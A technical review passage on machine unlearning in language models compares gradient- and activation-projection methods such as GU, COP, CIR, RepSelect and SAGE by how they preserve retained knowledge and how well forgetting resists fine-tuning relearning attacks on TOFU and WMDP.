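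Slower training doesn't help with facts outside the sample. GU computes its retain gradients on a small batch from the retain set, and TOFU's retain set doesn't include the capital of France. Suppose a model has three weights, the forgetting step is (3, 1, 2), the sampled retain gradient is (1, 1, 0), and the gradient for the question about France is (1, 1, 1). The original step would raise the loss on that question by 6. The projected step is (1, −1, 2), which still raises it by 2. The projection gives the question some protection because its gradient resembles the sampled one. For a fact with the gradient (0, −1, 0), projection makes things worse, since the original step would lower the loss by 1 and the projected step raises it by 1.

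A same-token fact is thus exposed to the extent that its gradient differs from those in the sample. A developer could sample contexts that end in "Paris", but GU's experiments don't try this. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) raises the related objection that the retain gradient is an imperfect estimate, so projection may offer limited protection. Its method, SAGO, compares the forget and retain gradients weight by weight and suppresses the forgetting step wherever the two conflict.

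Protecting only the average of the retain examples is weaker still. In the two-weight example, the retain gradient (1, 1) could be the average of (2, 0) for one question and (0, 2) for another. The projected step (1, −1) doesn't change the average loss, but it raises the first question's loss by 2 and lowers the second's by 2. GU's theorem rules this out by requiring the step to be at right angles to both gradients. With only two weights, no direction meets that requirement, so the model can't forget. A real model has billions of weights and so many more directions available, but each additional protected example can remove another one.

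Activations offer a stronger form of protection, as Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, show. If a layer's weight change ΔW satisfies

ΔW a_r = 0

for the activations a_r of a protected context, then the layer's output for that context doesn't change, whatever the answer token is. To get such a change, their method, COP, removes from each update the part that responds to stored activations. This is the calculation behind the earlier example with forget activations (2, 1) and retained activations (2, −1). Subtracting from the first vector its component along the second leaves (0.8, 1.6), and an update that responds to this vector has no effect on the retained context.

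If the condition holds for every trainable layer and every token position of an example, the model's output on that example stays exactly the same for steps of any size. This guarantee also requires freezing any weights that the projection doesn't cover, such as the input embeddings.

COP was built to stop new deletion requests from disturbing earlier ones, so the contexts it protects are old forget sets rather than retained facts. The algebra would be the same for retained facts. Belieni and colleagues note that COP does not cover paraphrases of a protected text, and this limitation would apply to retained facts too.

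### When forgetting and retaining are hard to separate

Projection leaves little of the update if the forget and retain gradients point in nearly the same direction. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, measured the cosine of the angle between them. It was positive in every setting, so raising the loss on the forget set also raised it on the retain set. The cosine was low when they removed a whole class of images from a classifier, but high when they removed a random tenth of the images and on TOFU.

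Their method, ROSU, moves the weights in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest while staying at right angles to the retain gradient. For a step of fixed length, the forget loss then rises by sin θ times as much as it would without the restriction. To make up for this, the step has to be 1/sin θ times as long, and the damage from curvature, which grows with the square of the length, can be 1/sin²θ times as large:

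| Cosine between the gradients | Forgetting per step | Step length for equal forgetting | Curvature damage at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.9 | 44% | 2.3 times | 5 times |
| 0.99 | 14% | 7 times | 50 times |

When almost nothing of the update remains after the projection, ROSU skips the forgetting step and trains only on retained data. Cai and colleagues report that ROSU came closer to a retrained model than the methods it was compared with on every image benchmark. On TOFU and WMDP, they claim only that it is competitive.

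*Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) considered the same danger for its own projection method and found that the gradients of an ImageNet classifier were not highly aligned during most of the unlearning. It cites as evidence that the cosine was consistently above or below zero, but this would also be true of strongly aligned gradients. Results from an image classifier are also little evidence about TOFU, where the forgotten and retained questions come from the same templates.

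Those templates may make a high cosine less serious than it appears in the table. Sin θ describes the rise in the forget loss, and much of that loss comes from wording that even the oracle predicts correctly. The average forget and retain gradients probably overlap mostly in the ability to answer biographical questions in this style, which an unlearned model should keep. The part of the forget gradient left after projection could be short and still contain most of what is specific to the forgotten authors. Computing the angle only on tokens that state a fact would test this. If the gradients were still nearly parallel on those tokens, projection would protect the retain set mainly by preventing forgetting.

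### Removing what many texts have in common

Sondej and Yang looked for the shared part in activations and gradients rather than in the finished weight update. They had measured an overlap between unlearning the capitals of France and Spain. Using a third fact, the capital of Italy, they identified the weights likely to cause harm and left them out of the update. They then measured the ratio of disruption, the update's unwanted effect on the fact that Madrid is Spain's capital, to transfer, its wanted effect on the paraphrase "France's capital is Paris". Masking whole rows and columns of the weight matrix, instead of single weights, reduced this ratio from 33% to 5%.

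Each update is a product of activations and gradients, so the harm runs along whole rows and columns of a weight matrix. The weights affected differ between Madrid and Rome, and a mask made from one misses many of those affected by the other. SAGO also filters weight by weight, so it may have the same weakness. But this was a single illustration using three nearly identical sentences with different cities as answers, so it doesn't show what happens to other facts about Paris.

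Their full method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), doesn't need a control fact. It assumes that a direction found in many texts is unlikely to be specific to the fact being forgotten. For each feed-forward block that it trains, CIR does the following:

1. It runs the forget texts through the model and stores the activations entering the block and the gradients at its output.
2. It computes the mean of each, and the leading principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. Sondej and Yang chose 24 components for activations and 36 for gradients.
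3. On the next pass through the texts, it subtracts from every activation and gradient vector its components along these directions.
4. It multiplies what is left of the two vectors to form the weight update, and applies it.
5. After each pass it recomputes the directions, because they drift as the model changes.

Suppose the forget activations are (10, 1), a retained context has (10, 0.1), and the mean lies along the first coordinate. An ordinary update would affect the retained context 99% as strongly as the forget context (100.1 against 101). After CIR removes the first coordinate, the update affects the retained context only 10% as strongly (0.1 against 1). Its effect on the forget context also falls to about a hundredth of what it was, so the method needs a larger step. Sondej and Yang rescale every update to a fixed length.

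CIR works with any forgetting loss. Sondej and Yang recommend one that pushes the output of each feed-forward block towards being orthogonal to its original output. This loss contains no unembedding vector, so "Paris" has no special role in it. Its effect on the question about France depends on how much of that question's activations the collapse removes. With an output-level loss, the collapse would probably not remove the "Paris" part of the gradient if only one forgotten fact had that answer, because the direction would be too rare to appear among the leading components.

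The researchers tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with facts from WMDP. After unlearning, they attacked the model by fine-tuning it on 80% of the facts, then tested it on the rest, about 22 questions on biology and 33 on cybersecurity. They stopped CIR once the model's loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%. At that limit, neither of the two other methods lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so the researchers ran those methods until the loss had risen by 3%. After the attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times as large as that of the better of the other two methods on biology and 30 times as large on cybersecurity.

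These ratios are large mostly because the competing methods achieved so little. In a later study with the same kind of biology questions, accuracy started at 64%, so a factor of 80 would mean that the better competing method lowered it by less than one percentage point. The unequal limits on damage also complicate the comparison. A looser limit usually helps a method because it can forget more. But if damage makes forgetting easier to undo, as Sondej and Yang believe, the looser limit also makes the competing methods' forgetting less likely to last.

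In the later version, RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues gave all methods the same limit on how far the model's predictions on WikiText could move, and tuned each method for its result after the attack. RepSelect finds the common directions from the summed weight gradient and weakens them instead of deleting them. It multiplies the component along direction i by λ_min/λ_i, where λ_i is that direction's singular value and λ_min is the smallest among the 512 directions it adjusts. A direction with 50 times the smallest singular value therefore keeps 2% of its component. RepSelect makes the whole edit in a single update after one pass through the data.

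RepSelect was tested on five forget sets, two of them unwanted tendencies such as flattery, and three models. In all 15 combinations, it lowered the probability of the forgotten answers, measured after the attack, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five rival methods, with a median of 10. On biology with Llama-3.1-8B, that probability was 0.017 after unlearning and 0.033 after the attack. When the prompt included five similar questions with answers, accuracy was 0.001 after RepSelect, 0.15 to 0.51 after the rival methods, and 0.52 for the original model.

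These comparisons are much better than the first ones, but they don't include TOFU, because Sondej and colleagues avoid benchmarks that first insert the knowledge by fine-tuning. We therefore can't compare RepSelect directly with TULIP. Sondej and colleagues now recommend a variant that takes the common directions from the retain set instead of the forget set. This makes the method more similar to GU and more dependent on which retained texts the developer has.

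### Does forgetting without damage last longer?

Sondej and Yang did 50 unlearning runs, followed each with the same fine-tuning attack, and divided each run at the point where the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. The attack undid most of the forgetting that came after that point, but it never raised accuracy above its level at that point, so the forgetting achieved before the disruption lasted.

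Their explanation is that when a method damages general representations, the model fails on dangerous questions mostly because of that damage, not because it has lost the dangerous facts. Other texts on the same subject use the same representations, so an attacker who trains the model on those texts repairs the damage, and the old answers return. If this is right, protecting utility also makes forgetting more durable, so a developer doesn't have to trade one for the other.

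The 0.1% threshold calls for some caution because they found it by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held. The questions a model forgets first may also differ from those it forgets later. However, when they let CIR continue to 1% disruption, its accuracy after the attack improved very little, which fits their account.

Sondej and colleagues later found more direct evidence in the weights. They measured how much of each weight change fell along the 50 directions in which activations on the forget set vary most. Within the set of directions they analysed, the share was 34% for a fine-tuning attacker and 33–41% for the rival unlearning methods, but about 6% for RepSelect.

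In their work on dominant and minor components, Xiao and colleagues derive a similar result from a simplified, linear model of training. Let σ_k² be the variance of the activations along component k. Unlearning then changes the squared activation along that component roughly in proportion to σ_k², and an attack of T steps recovers a share of the change equal to

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where c is a constant. Suppose an attack recovers 90% of the change along one component. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack recovers only about 2%.

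Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the mean and the leading components from the hidden states before computing the forgetting loss. CIR instead removes them from the vectors that form the update, so the two can be combined. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, with MLP Breaking as the name for Sondej and Yang's loss:

| Method | MMLU | Rise in WikiText loss | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
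|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | – | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 20.7% | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 20.2% | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 0.6% | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 0.6% | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 13.2% | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 10.5% | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 0.1% | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 0.1% | 25.9 | 31.6 |

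CIR provides nearly all the protection of general ability. MCU alone does little for durability, but it helps when combined with CIR. These results come from a different group and support CIR.

The table also shows that low disruption doesn't guarantee durable forgetting. RMU with CIR raised the WikiText loss by only 0.6%, but relearning still brought accuracy from 28.0% back to 50.5%. The last two rows have the same 0.1% rise, yet relearning restored 17 points in one and 6 in the other. The second model had forgotten less to begin with, so it is fairer to compare the final accuracies of 37.2% and 31.6%, a modest gap on a test this small. Where the update lies seems to affect durability even when the measured damage is equal.

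Heavy damage can also last, as it did in the models that Xu, Yue and colleagues pushed to collapse. So utility and durability are probably correlated only while the damage is fairly small. A 0.1% limit on average loss can hide damage to same-token knowledge, as TOFU's averages can.

### Cleaning the finished update

SAGE applies the correction after unlearning is over. It needs the original model, the unlearned model and a few retained examples, so a developer can use it on an update that someone else produced. For each weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward blocks, it takes the difference Δ between the two models. It then runs 128 retained examples through the original model, stacks the activations that enter the matrix as the rows of X, and keeps only the leading directions of X. The corrected update T minimises

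‖T − Δ‖² + λ‖XT‖²

The first term keeps T close to the original update, which contains the forgetting. The second penalises any effect on the retained activations. The solution is

T = (I + λXᵀX)⁻¹ Δ

which multiplies the part of the update along each retained direction i by 1/(1 + λσ_i²), where σ_i is the direction's singular value. With the default λ = 5, a direction with σ² = 0.01 keeps 95% of its part, one with σ² = 1 keeps 17%, and one with σ² = 100 keeps 0.2%. Everything outside these directions stays as it was. SAGE then scales the corrected update up or down, using a separate sample of forget questions, so that the model forgets about as much as before.

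Zhang and colleagues applied SAGE to six unlearning methods on TOFU, with three models and three forget splits. Average extraction strength on the retain set rose from 0.587 to 0.741, while on the forget set it fell slightly, from 0.127 to 0.123. The gain was largest where a method had done a lot of damage. For NPO on the 5% split with the 8B model, the retain figure rose from 0.18 to 0.60. RMU had done almost no damage in that setting, so there was little to recover. In the WMDP cybersecurity experiments, average MMLU accuracy rose from 49.6% to 52.1%. For a 3B model, SAGE took about 9 minutes and under 8 GiB of memory, much less than the unlearning.

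TOFU's utility score improved only from 0.609 to 0.623 on average, and with the 8B model it fell in 10 of 18 cases. In eight of those ten, the score before the correction was higher than the target model's. With UNDIAL on the 5% split, SAGE reversed both changes seen earlier, raising extraction strength on the retain set from 0.51 to 0.96 and lowering the utility score from 0.69 to 0.65.

The recovery in extraction strength was measured on text about other invented authors, and the 128 examples come from that same retain set. The question about France benefits only to the extent that its activations lie along the directions those examples use. Adding examples helped somewhat. On the 10% split, with the 1B model and weighted gradient ascent, extraction strength on the retain set rose from 0.713 with 16 examples to 0.734 with 128 and 0.764 with 256.
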